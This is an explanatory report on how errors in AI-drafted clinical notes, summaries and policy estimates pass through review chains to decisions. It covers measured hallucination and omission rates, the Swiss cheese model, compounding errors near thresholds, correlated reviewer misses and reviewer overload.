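# How AI errors reach policy and clinical decisions, and how much error is tolerable

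## AI outputs, review chains and decisions

Doctors, hospitals and government departments use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to draft clinical notes, suggest diagnoses, summarise case files and help write reports. Most of the drafting tools run on a large language model (LLM), the type of text-generating AI system behind chatbots. An AI output is anything an AI system produces that someone may act on, such as a note, summary, score, recommendation or citation. Some outputs are wrong, and institutions rely on people, and increasingly on other software, to catch the errors before anyone acts on them. The harm an error does therefore depends on these checks as well as on the AI system.

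### From a draft to a decision

*Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital case in which an AI error passes through review and affects a prescribing decision. A patient with several illnesses is going home after doctors changed the medication. An LLM inside the electronic health record writes the discharge summary. The summary is mostly right, but the LLM misreads a note about stopping one drug and lists that drug as continued. The resident, a doctor still in training, hurriedly skims the draft and signs it. The patient's primary care physician reads the signed summary and goes on prescribing the drug. The patient has an adverse reaction and returns to hospital. Visit notes that software drafts for ordinary consultations follow the same route. The clinician signs the note, it enters the record,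 and the next clinician prescribes from it.

In government, AI output usually takes longer to reach a decision, and more people read it first. Suppose a minister asks what a change to a housing subsidy would cost. An official has a chatbot summarise the published studies and draft several paragraphs, including an estimate. A senior colleague and an economist comment on the draft, the department publishes the report, and the minister picks an option based on it. Lucy Rigby, a UK Treasury minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that officials there do use AI tools alongside other evidence to produce policy drafts, and apply their own judgement to the result. She also said the department does not use AI to draft legislation. Her answer appears in Parallel Parliament's *Treasury* (2026).

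The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of US physicians used at least one AI application in their practice early in 2026, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offered. About 28% used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes. A survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, found that more than half of US physicians were using AI daily by November (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*).

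OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' medical questions, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, and clinicians often asked about fields outside their own. A clinician who asks because they do not know the field is poorly placed to notice a wrong answer.

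The figures for government are rougher. Makridis reported for the polling company Gallup, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, that 43% of US public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, and 21% used it daily or several times a week. The official US inventory, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 federal uses of AI, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The remainder includes plans and retired projects, and the count leaves out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community, as FedScoop reported. The inventory doesn't show how many decisions each project affects.

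### Terms for errors and checks

In both the discharge case and the housing case, the software is decision support, meaning that it informs a decision that a person or institution formally makes. The review chain is the series of human or automated checks between the AI output and that decision. Some chains are very short. In another of Moëll and Sand Aronsson's hypothetical cases, a junior emergency doctor types the symptoms of a patient with unusual chest pain into a general-purpose chatbot and is the only person who sees its output. The chatbot ranks muscle pain and anxiety as most likely, the doctor puts off the blood test for heart damage, and the patient's heart attack is diagnosed late.

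Unfiltered reliance means acting on an AI output without any check that could have caught an error in it. It can occur even when someone signs off on the output, as when a doctor signs an AI-written note without reading it. The word "reliance" by itself means the probability that a person follows the AI's output, which is good when the output is right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking it oneself, and experiments have measured it in clinicians and officials.

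Wrong outputs include fabrications, omissions and misstatements. A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is invented content presented as fact, such as a study that nobody wrote. An omission is a fact or action that should be in the output but is missing. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative case in which an AI system recommends an antibiotic for a child's ear infection but leaves the child's weight out of the dose. A misstatement gets wrong something that the record had right, as the discharge summary did when it wrongly continued the drug.

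A check's miss rate is the share of wrong outputs it fails to catch. The escape rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong and pass every check. If 40 of 1,000 notes are wrong and a single reviewer catches 30 of them, the reviewer's miss rate is 25% and the escape rate is 1%. The escape rate can therefore be low even when the reviewer is poor, as long as the software seldom errs.

### Five events, five rates

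Talk of AI "errors" often runs together five different events. The discharge case contains all of them.

| Event | In the discharge case | How to measure its rate |
|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | The summary lists a stopped drug as continued | Compare outputs with the source notes or a recording |
| The wrong output could harm | Continuing the drug could cause a serious reaction | Ask clinical reviewers what might follow |
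| A person accepts it | The resident signs the summary | Examine edits and signatures |
| It changes a decision | The physician prescribes a drug that the patient should have stopped | Compare with decisions made without the AI output |
| It injures someone | The patient has a reaction and returns to hospital | Follow patients up, with a comparison group |

Suppose an AI tool drafts 1,000 discharge summaries and 50 contain an error. Ten of those errors could harm the patient, doctors sign six of the ten without correcting them, three of the six change a prescription, and one patient is harmed. A report could accurately give the tool's error rate as 5%, 1%, 0.6%, 0.3% or 0.1%, depending on which of these outcomes is counted. The last rate can't be calculated from the first alone, because each step depends on the reviewers, the patients and the kind of mistake.

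Not every error goes through the events in order. People accept many errors that could never hurt anyone, such as a misspelt street name. A changed prescription may injure nobody because a pharmacist queries it or the patient tolerates the drug. In government, the injury may be a family's lost income or money spent on a programme that does not work. In the second case, there may be no identifiable victim to follow up.

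Researchers most easily blur the distinction between potential harm, which is harm that reviewers judge an error could cause, and harm observed in a person. Mui and colleagues propose that hospitals review AI failures in the way surgeons review operations that went badly. Their reviews would cover the output, the output that would have been safe and the action the clinician took. Yet their intake form has a single field for harm that occurred or plausibly could have, which is reasonable for learning from near misses but unsuitable for calculating a rate of harm. In one of their cases, a pill bottle wrongly gives a daily dose of methotrexate, a drug that many patients take once a week and that can be dangerous if taken daily, and the AI system accepts that dose. The potential harm is severe, but no patient was injured because the case is a written vignette.

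### Gross errors and small inaccuracies

An LLM makes a gross error when it names a drug that does not exist. Such errors are rare and fairly easy to stop, because pharmacies do not stock the drug and anyone who looks up the name finds nothing, but they are dangerous if nobody checks.

A cost estimate that is 3% too low passes nearly every check because no reader will spot the error by eye. It usually makes no difference, since the minister would have chosen the same option at the true figure. But it matters when the decision depends on a threshold. If projects under £100 million get quick approval, a project that will cost £101 million wrongly qualifies when it is estimated at £98 million. A small error also matters when it recurs in the same direction across thousands of benefit payments, because the total is large even though no single case looks odd.

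How serious an error is, however, doesn't determine how visible it is. The drug in the discharge summary is real, the dose is plausible, and the patient was taking it last week, so a reviewer who reads only the summary has no reason to suspect a mistake. Serious errors that look ordinary are probably the hardest for a review chain to catch, and a single accuracy score counts them the same as rounding errors.

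### Reason's layered defences

The standard picture of a review chain comes from *Human error* (Reason, 2000), in which James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, compared the defences of a hazardous system to slices of Swiss cheese. Some defences are engineered, such as alarms, and others depend on people or procedures. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. An accident usually happens only when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through. AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a US government patient-safety page, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. The defences it lists include a convention for marking left and right on scans, a surgeon signing the site when first meeting the patient, and a second check of the record and the mark in the operating room.

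Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, lapses and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the patient or system, and their effect is usually short-lived. Latent conditions arise from earlier decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures. They include understaffing, time pressure and untrustworthy alarms, and they can lie dormant for years. The resident's skim-reading was an active failure, and the workload behind it was a latent condition. A screen that shows the AI draft without the source note beside it would be another latent condition.

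*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the Swiss cheese model to several people. James Reason began studying everyday error after spooning cat food into a teapot in the early 1970s. The layers came from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer whose industry already placed safeguards one behind another, a practice it called "defence in depth". In a pub in 1987, Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who headed an air-safety investigation bureau in Canberra, proposed the Swiss cheese image in the early 1990s, and Reason used it in 2000 to simplify the model for medical readers.

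Larouzee and Le Coze recount the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's objection that the simple version of the Swiss cheese model treats barriers as independent and leaves it partly to chance whether their holes line up. The assumption of independence matters a great deal for AI. If two checks each miss one error in ten, independently of each other, one error in a hundred gets past both. If both reviewers are equally rushed, or trust the same faulty record, the figure could be close to one in ten. Correlated misses occur when two or more checks miss the same errors, and they make the second check add less than it seems to.

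Leveson's objection is fairer to the drawing than to Reason's text. Understaffing is the kind of latent condition that opens holes in several slices at once, and a 1993 version of the diagram had an arrow from management decisions straight to the defences, which was dropped from the 2000 drawing. Reason later conceded that no experiment could refute the model, and said it was never meant to be scientific in that sense. Even specialists interpret the model differently. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, questioned 85 healthcare-quality professionals who said they knew it well. When asked how to make care safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, though both answers fit the model.

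It is most useful for asking which checks exist and what could weaken several of them together. It is a poor basis for multiplying miss rates. It also leaves out that a failed check can make an error more dangerous, as the discharge case shows. The primary care physician was reading a document with a doctor's signature on it, and had more reason to believe it than an unsigned draft.

### The comparison with unaided decisions

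Reason's premise was that people err even in the best organisations, and that the best people often make the worst mistakes. A resident writing the discharge summary by hand might also have copied the stopped drug from an old list. The effect of an AI tool is therefore the difference between outcomes with it and outcomes without it. If errors in handwritten summaries would have injured three patients in every thousand, and errors in AI-drafted ones injure two, the tool has reduced harm, even if those two patients would have been fine under the old system. A tool with a low error rate can still increase harm if it replaces people who made fewer errors or caught more of them.

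The alternative to an AI output may be a summary that reaches the physician a week late, or a policy answer that an official gives from memory, rather than the work of a careful expert with enough time. Choosing the right comparison takes local knowledge, and the choice greatly affects error tolerance, the highest error rate at which a use keeps expected harm below a stated limit. A hospital that sets the limit at the harm its doctors cause unaided will accept a less accurate tool than a hospital that requires the tool to reduce that harm.

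## How often AI outputs are wrong, and why the measured rate varies

The number of errors that reach a decision depends first on how many are in the AI outputs sent for review. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites published fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of this spread reflects differences between AI systems and tasks, but a good part probably comes from what researchers count as an error and whether they calculate the rate per sentence or per document.

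### A census of three AI scribes

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes and searched the resulting 565 notes for errors. They did the work at Composo, which builds and sells evaluation tools and so benefits if buyers conclude that scribes need independent testing. However, they published their prompts and all their verified findings, and did not use Composo's products to count the errors.

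All 142 consultations used fictional patients. Actors played the patients in 57 recorded consultations with UK primary-care clinicians, and another 45 were simulated US outpatient visits. The team wrote the other 40 and, in 30 of them, planted details that scribes tend to mishandle.

Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, checked every note twelve times, looking for one known type of mistake on each of the first eleven passes and for anything else on the last. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each reread the note and the transcript, with instructions to reject any candidate they could justify rejecting. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings. Many describe the same mistake, and one way of grouping them gives about 265 distinct errors.

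At least one verified failure appeared in 177 notes (31.3%). The rate was highest in the UK recordings, at 43.4%, and was 18.3% in the scripts with planted traps, so the traps did not inflate the overall rate. The rate ranged from 21% to 42% across the three scribe products, but this isn't a fair ranking because one product received a written transcript and the other two worked from audio.

The largest group of failures, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. One note halved a paracetamol dose. Another replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

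AI scribes also filled gaps with invented names and sexes (93 findings). One recorded a patient whose name was inaudible as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In 53 findings, all from one product, the note left out a diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient. In another 44 findings, a scribe turned a phrase such as "yesterday" into a calendar date.

Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note described the rash under a physical-examination heading. These 42 findings came from only ten consultations, but they are worrying because a later doctor would assume that a colleague had seen the rash. Recording planned tests as already done (32 findings) is similarly dangerous, because if the record shows that a patient has had a heart tracing, nobody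 may notice that it still needs booking.

The scribes had no access to patient records, which in many clinics would supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%. That is probably the better starting point for a clinic whose scribe is connected to its records, although Fox and colleagues caution that it is not an estimate for one. Real consultations are also longer and messier than the ones tested.

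Clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing the verdicts of the panel of models. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But the two also judged that all 13 of the rejected candidates the team had mixed in were real errors. Either the models had rejected real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when they are shown a suspected error.

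### The same notes under a different instruction

Fox and colleagues then measured how much their count depended on the instruction they gave the reviewing models. They had Claude Opus 5 rejudge all 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes. They changed only the instruction, keeping the model, its settings, the notes and the transcripts the same.

Claude Opus 5 upheld 121 candidates (9.3%) under the original instruction, which was to reject any candidate that was a paraphrase, a normal convention of note-writing, a justified clinical inference or clinically unimportant, and to reject if in doubt. It upheld 1,023 (79.0%) under the new instruction, which was to think like someone reading the note before sign-off and uphold anything such a reader would reasonably want fixed, however minor or arguable. The 1,023 included all of the original 121.

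The 79.0% is a share of suspected errors, not the scribes' error rate. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The choice of model had a smaller effect. GPT-5.5, working alone under the original instruction, found at least one error in 54.8% of the same notes. A vendor could therefore report errors in 28% of the scribes' notes and a critic could report 97%, and both would have counted correctly by their own standard.

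The new instruction also changed which kinds of error counted. Under the original instruction, only 4.3% of candidate errors involving text under the wrong heading were counted, compared with 88.5% under the new one. Whether misplaced text is an error depends on the reader, because a doctor who looks only at the medication list may miss a drug that a doctor who reads the whole note would see.

The number of omissions counted depends especially on the standard used. A reviewer can check an invented fact against the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note at all. Across the census, the models upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications and 6.1% of suspected omissions. The team examined 40 of the rejected omissions and found that the models had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Omissions make up 23% of the errors in the census, compared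 with 54% to 86% in audits with human reviewers. Some of that gap may also exist because AI systems have difficulty noticing what is absent.

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Fox et al., 2026), by researchers at a clinical documentation vendor, argues that many evaluations confuse medical inference with fabrication. It reports that reclassifying reasonable inferences as supported cut the share of the vendor's notes containing a fabrication from 35.2% to 9.1%. The distinction is sensible, but a vendor has an interest in counting more statements as reasonable inferences.

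An error rate means little unless the reader knows what counted as an error, and what should count depends on how the rate will be used. A hospital estimating harm needs to count errors that could change a patient's care. If it wants to know how much editing its doctors will have to do, it should count everything they would correct.

### Rates per sentence and per statement

The 1.47% at the bottom of the published range comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write notes from 25 of the UK recordings that the census also used, under 18 set-ups. Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician resolved disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 had no support in the transcript. The paper calls all of these hallucinations, but only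 82 were fabrications, and another 56 were negations that mostly contradicted what someone had said. The doctors also marked 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as relevant information that the note had left out.

The doctors classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. They rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, compared with 17% of the omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true per error, but omissions were so much more common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors.

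According to the paper by Asgari and colleagues, all seven authors worked for Tortus AI, a London company, and the baseline prompts came from the company's product. The 1.47% error rate is an average over good and bad set-ups. One version, which made GPT-4 list facts before writing the note, produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, against four with a simpler prompt. Because notes averaged about 29 sentences, the share of notes with an error is much higher than the share of sentences with one.

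A tool that hospitals already use did far worse on a similar measure. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues on Epic IP Insights, which summarises patients' notes within the records of a seven-hospital system. An automated detector broke 671 summaries into 40,452 statements and marked 11.79% of them as hallucinated, or about seven per summary.

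The 11.79% figure depends on the accuracy of the detector, which agreed with physicians on 97% of statements, but in a test of only five summaries. Even if that agreement held everywhere, a detector that is wrong about 3% of statements could report 11.79% when the true rate was anywhere from about 9% to 15%. The summarising tool was also inconsistent. When it repeated a summary, only 38% of the 385 pairs had the same meaning, so a clinician who has checked one version can't assume that the next is right. The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. That may matter less than it seems to, because hospital notes repeat one another a great deal, but a summary can't include a fact that appears only in a note the tool didn't use.

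Tools of this kind can fabricate less often than that. Duke University's health innovation institute built and runs Scout, which answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports that a manual review of 187 Scout claims found no fabricated content. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be between 1% and 2%, but 12% is very unlikely if the reviewers applied a similar standard.

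Many documents can also contain errors even when those errors have little potential for harm. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found fabrications in 42% of 100 summaries written by GPT-4 and omissions in 47%. Only a third were free of error. Yet the average potential harm of an error was 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three errors by GPT-4 and an older model combined had the potential for permanent harm or worse.

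### Potential harm in specialist advice

A scribe's note can be checked against a transcript, but to check advice about what to do next, researchers need experts to decide what good advice would have been. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from 100 written consultations in which a primary care doctor had asked a Stanford specialist for help. For each case they listed the tests, drugs and other actions a doctor might plausibly choose, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated how harmful it would be to take each action if it was wrong, or to omit it if it was right. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed that it was.

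In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead cautiously with protective medication. The paper presents this as an example of a weaker answer.

Wu and colleagues tested 24 AI systems in 2026 and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Tools that search medical literature before answering did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The study also scored a plan to do nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Compared with that plan, the weakest system reduced the share by only a third and the best by more than nine-tenths.

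These are rates of potential harm, and the scoring was strict. An AI system graded the answers and often counted an action as omitted if the advice implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well arrange unprompted. The higher rates are realistic for a reader who treats the advice as complete, but they overstate the danger to one who uses it as a second opinion. Wu and two of the senior authors consult for Google or Google DeepMind, whose models were among those tested and those used for grading. However, the grading models from Google and Anthropic agreed with physicians about equally well, and both ranked OpenAI's models highest.

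Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored better in both conditions that allowed AI, on a measure that combined both kinds of error and weighted them by severity. The physicians with AI still scored below leading models working alone, partly because they left out some of GPT-5.4's good recommendations. Human review can therefore remove correct advice as well as miss errors. If the physicians had adopted all of GPT-5.4's recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' own plans and the AI's.

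### Units and human baselines

| Study | Unit | Measured rate | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentence in a note | 1.47% unsupported | Doctors |
| Yesil Science, on Epic IP Insights | Statement in a summary | 11.79% marked as hallucinated | Automated detector |
| Fox and colleagues | Whole note | 31.3% with a verified failure | AI models, with clinicians checking samples |
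| Wu and colleagues | Consultation case | 2.9% to 24.6% with a potentially severe error | AI grader using physicians' ratings |

The rates don't rank the systems by safety, because they depend on how each study counted errors. Most of the systems in the last row would have much higher error rates if the graders had counted every error, and the notes in the first row would have a higher rate if the doctors had counted by whole note.

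Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes to compare with the scribes'. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier finding that human-written notes contain about one error and four omissions each. Their best set-up produced three hallucinations and 54 omissions in 25 notes, or roughly 0.1 and 2 per note. Both rates are lower than those for human notes, but a different team judged the human notes, and the census shows how much the choice of judges can matter.

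Comparisons are more informative when the same people judge both AI and clinician documents, and for notes and summaries these comparisons mostly favour clinicians. Fox and colleagues describe a test in which raters who did not know the source scored notes by eighteen humans higher on every aspect of quality than notes by eleven AI scribes. They also cite a vendor's study of its own product, which found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that senior doctors found more inaccuracies in AI-drafted hospital summaries than in physician-written ones in a pilot covering 100 admissions. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians gave the AI summary the higher overall rating for only 25 of 70 simulated patient records.

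In the benchmark of specialist consultations, by contrast, many AI systems outscored the physicians. The tasks differ, because a clinician writing a note was in the room and knows what happened, while a generalist facing a specialist's question often lacks the knowledge an LLM can supply.

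## How small error rates add up

An error rate of 1% or 2% may be harmless for a single sentence or step. But a clinical note has dozens of sentences, a decision may take several steps, and a hospital or government department repeats the process thousands of times. Calculations of how these errors add up often assume that the errors are independent, but they usually aren't.

### Many parts and many steps

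If each of the n parts of an output has a probability p of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Asgari and colleagues found that 1.47% of sentences were unsupported. At that rate, a 30-sentence note has a 36% chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on overloaded review, cites this per-sentence rate as hallucinations in 1.47% of "cases". Most readers would take that to mean one note in 68, but the true figure is probably closer to one in three.

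The errors in those notes were clustered, with 54 of the 191 unsupported sentences coming from a single set-up that produced only 25 of the 450 notes. Treating that set-up separately in the calculation lowers the expected share of notes with an error from about 35% to 31%, because more of the errors fall in the same notes. However the errors are distributed, the share of 30-sentence notes with an error can't exceed 30 × 1.47%, or about 44%.

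The same formula applies to a chain of steps. Five steps that are each right 98% of the time are all right about 90% of the time. *GraphFlow* (2026) describes a clinical pilot in which software created an order in the health record on 97.08% of attempts. Ten independent steps with that success rate would all succeed only 74% of the time. In practice, as the paper points out, one outage can stop several steps at once, and a retry or a staff member can correct a failed step.

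*Odds Law* (2026) gives limits on a chain's reliability that hold even when the steps' errors are not independent. If every step must be right, the chain is at most as reliable as its weakest step, and its failure rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. For the five steps at 98%, reliability must be between 90% and 98%. If the errors are independent, it is 90.4%, close to the worst case. Reliability is higher when errors cluster in the same chains, because fewer chains then fail.

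Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how errors build up when nobody checks the work between steps. They gave 19 LLMs pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger into one file per spending category and then merging the files again. After ten pairs, the three best models they tested, all since superseded, had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

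GPT-5.4 lost less content over ten pairs of edits than a constant error rate would predict. It preserved 94.3% through the first pair, which would leave about 56% after ten pairs at the same rate, but it preserved 71.5%. The losses were also uneven. About 80% of the damage came from pairs of edits in which a document lost at least ten percentage points, and 55% of GPT-5.4's runs included at least one such pair. Short tests also predicted performance on long tasks poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one pair of edits, but ended at 48% and 64%.

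### Inaccuracies that multiply

An estimate can be wrong even if each error in it is too small for a reader to notice. Suppose an AI-drafted costing of a housing subsidy multiplies five figures: the number of eligible households, the share that apply, the share that officials approve, the average weekly payment and the number of weeks. If each figure is 3% too high, the result is about 16% too high (1.03⁵ ≈ 1.16), so a programme that will cost £100 million appears to cost £116 million.

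The estimate is off by the full 16% only if every error goes the same way. If three of the figures are 3% too high and two are 3% too low, the estimate is only 2.8% too high. If the direction of each error is random, the estimate is typically off by about 7%. Errors are most likely to go the same way when the figures share a source, as when a chatbot takes all five from a campaign group that wants the subsidy to look expensive. Adding is also safer than multiplying, since if five budget items are each 3% too high, their total is only 3% too high.

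### Errors near a cut-off

Some dosing rules have thresholds much like the £100 million limit for quick project approval. Doctors prescribe the blood thinner apixaban to prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The drug's official US label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, lists a usual dose of 5 mg twice a day. The dose falls to 2.5 mg for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and a creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more.

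An 81-year-old who weighs 61 kg and has normal creatinine meets only the age criterion and should get the full dose. If an AI-written note gives the weight as 59 kg, an error of about 3%, the patient appears to meet two criteria and gets half the dose, with less protection against stroke. An otherwise similar patient who weighs 75 kg would still get the full dose even if the note said 65 kg.

The number of wrong doses therefore depends on how many patients are near the cut-off. If a tool understates every weight by 3%, it changes the dose only for patients who weigh between 60 and 62 kg and meet exactly one of the other criteria. *A Risk Assessment of the Jaffe vs Enzymatic Method for Creatinine Measurement* shows the same effect in blood tests, where misclassification becomes more likely when bias moves results towards a decision limit and less likely when it moves them away. Misclassification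 is most common at a kidney-function score of 60 in a mostly healthy population and at 30 among patients with kidney disease. A tool that proved safe in one clinic may therefore cause more wrong decisions in another, even if its measurements are equally accurate in both. Repeating a biased measurement doesn't help, because the second result is off in the same direction.

Benefit rules can have even sharper cut-offs. Carer's Allowance is a UK benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. From April 2026 it pays £86.45 a week to carers who earn no more than £204 a week (Carers UK, *Government confirms benefit increases for 2026/27 including rise in Carer's Allowance*). A carer who earns a penny over the limit loses the whole payment (Centre for Care, *Welfare rights advisers navigating the welfare benefits system*, 2026).

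Suppose software that reads payslips overstates earnings by 1%. A carer who earns £203 a week appears to earn £205, which is over the earnings limit for Carer's Allowance, and wrongly loses £86.45 a week, or about £4,500 if the mistake lasts a year. A carer who earns £150 a week loses nothing. Many carers are probably close to the limit, because the government sets it near a common level of earnings. Sayce (2025) notes in *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* that the previous limit of £196 was in line with 16 hours' work at the National Living Wage, the statutory minimum for adults.

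### Two reviewers and the errors they share

If checks miss errors independently, the share of outputs with an uncaught error is the original error rate multiplied by the miss rate of each check. For example, if 2% of one million outputs are wrong, there are 20,000 errors. If two reviewers check the outputs in turn and each misses 40% of the errors that reach them, the first lets 8,000 through and the second lets through 40% of those, or 3,200.

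More errors get past two reviewers when their misses are correlated. The correlation, ρ, is 0 when one reviewer's miss doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 when both always miss the same errors. If each reviewer misses a share m of errors, the share that both miss is m² + ρm(1 − m). This is the equal-rates case of a formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026).

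| Correlation between reviewers' misses (ρ) | Share of errors both miss | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 3,200 |
| 0.3 | 23.2% | 4,640 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 5,600 |
| 1 | 40% | 8,000 |

At ρ = 0.5, an error that gets past the first reviewer has a 70% chance of getting past the second. At ρ = 1, the second reviewer catches none of the errors that the first missed.

Reviewers can miss the same errors even if they never confer. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 70%. Each reviewer still misses 40% of the errors overall. But 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones get past both reviewers, or 25% of all errors, which corresponds to ρ = 0.375 and 5,000 escaped errors. Some correlation is therefore likely whenever some errors are harder to spot than others.

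Researchers have measured how strongly the mistakes of two AI systems are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana had open-weight LLMs judge the same true and false claims, and found average correlations between 0.25 and 0.42, depending on the method and on whether the two models came from the same family. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 for AI reviewers looking for planted errors in astrophysics papers. In *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026), one AI reviewer found 56 of 150 errors and another found 64, but together they found only 85. Independent reviewers with the same success rates would have found about 96, and the difference implies a correlation of about 0.31.

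At that level of correlation, a second reviewer still stops many errors. About 45% more errors get through than if the two reviewers made mistakes independently, but far fewer than with a single reviewer. These figures may not apply to people, though, and the correlation between two rushed doctors could be much higher.

Making reviewers more accurate can help more than making the errors they miss less correlated. In the ρ = 0.5 example, halving the correlation cuts the escaped errors from 5,600 to 4,400, while lowering both miss rates from 40% to 30% cuts them to 3,900. Similarly, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim. Dividing the work may help more. If one reviewer checks every drug and dose and the other checks everything else, each may miss 40% of all errors, but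 they will miss few of the same ones.

These calculations assume that reviewers never make a correct output worse. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, drops that assumption. In its model, a check helps only if it repairs more errors than it creates. Suppose a reviewer of the million outputs catches 60% of the 20,000 errors and repairs 90% of those, which removes 10,800. The reviewer also questions 5% of the 980,000 correct outputs and spoils a fifth of those, which adds 9,800. The review therefore reduces the total by only 1,000. A reviewer's own mistakes matter more as errors become rarer, because there are more correct outputs to spoil.

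### More outputs for the same reviewers

A lower error rate can produce more errors if the number of outputs grows faster than the rate falls. Naito imagines a review agency, such as a patent office, that receives three times as many applications because applicants use AI, while better screening halves its error rate. The number of harmful approvals rises by half, since 3 × ½ = 1.5.

Naito then adds a limit on reviewers' time. The number of undetected errors is V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of outputs, p is the error rate per output, and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch. Reviewers can examine every output properly only if V times the time each output needs is within the hours they have. Beyond that point, they skip some outputs or rush all of them, and d falls.

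Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications a year, the most its staff can properly review. If 2% contain a serious error and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, 80 get through. If applications rise to 30,000 and only 1% contain a serious error, 120 errors get through, assuming reviewers still catch 60%. But if the staff can properly review only a third of the applications and approve the rest without proper review, they catch just 20% of the errors, and 240 get through. To get back to 80, the share of applications with a serious error would have to fall to about 0.33%, a sixth of the original 2%.

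Some evidence suggests that time pressure weakens review. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less valid on average. Applications can also increase suddenly. Japan's patent office received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. But one month's figure doesn't show a lasting increase.

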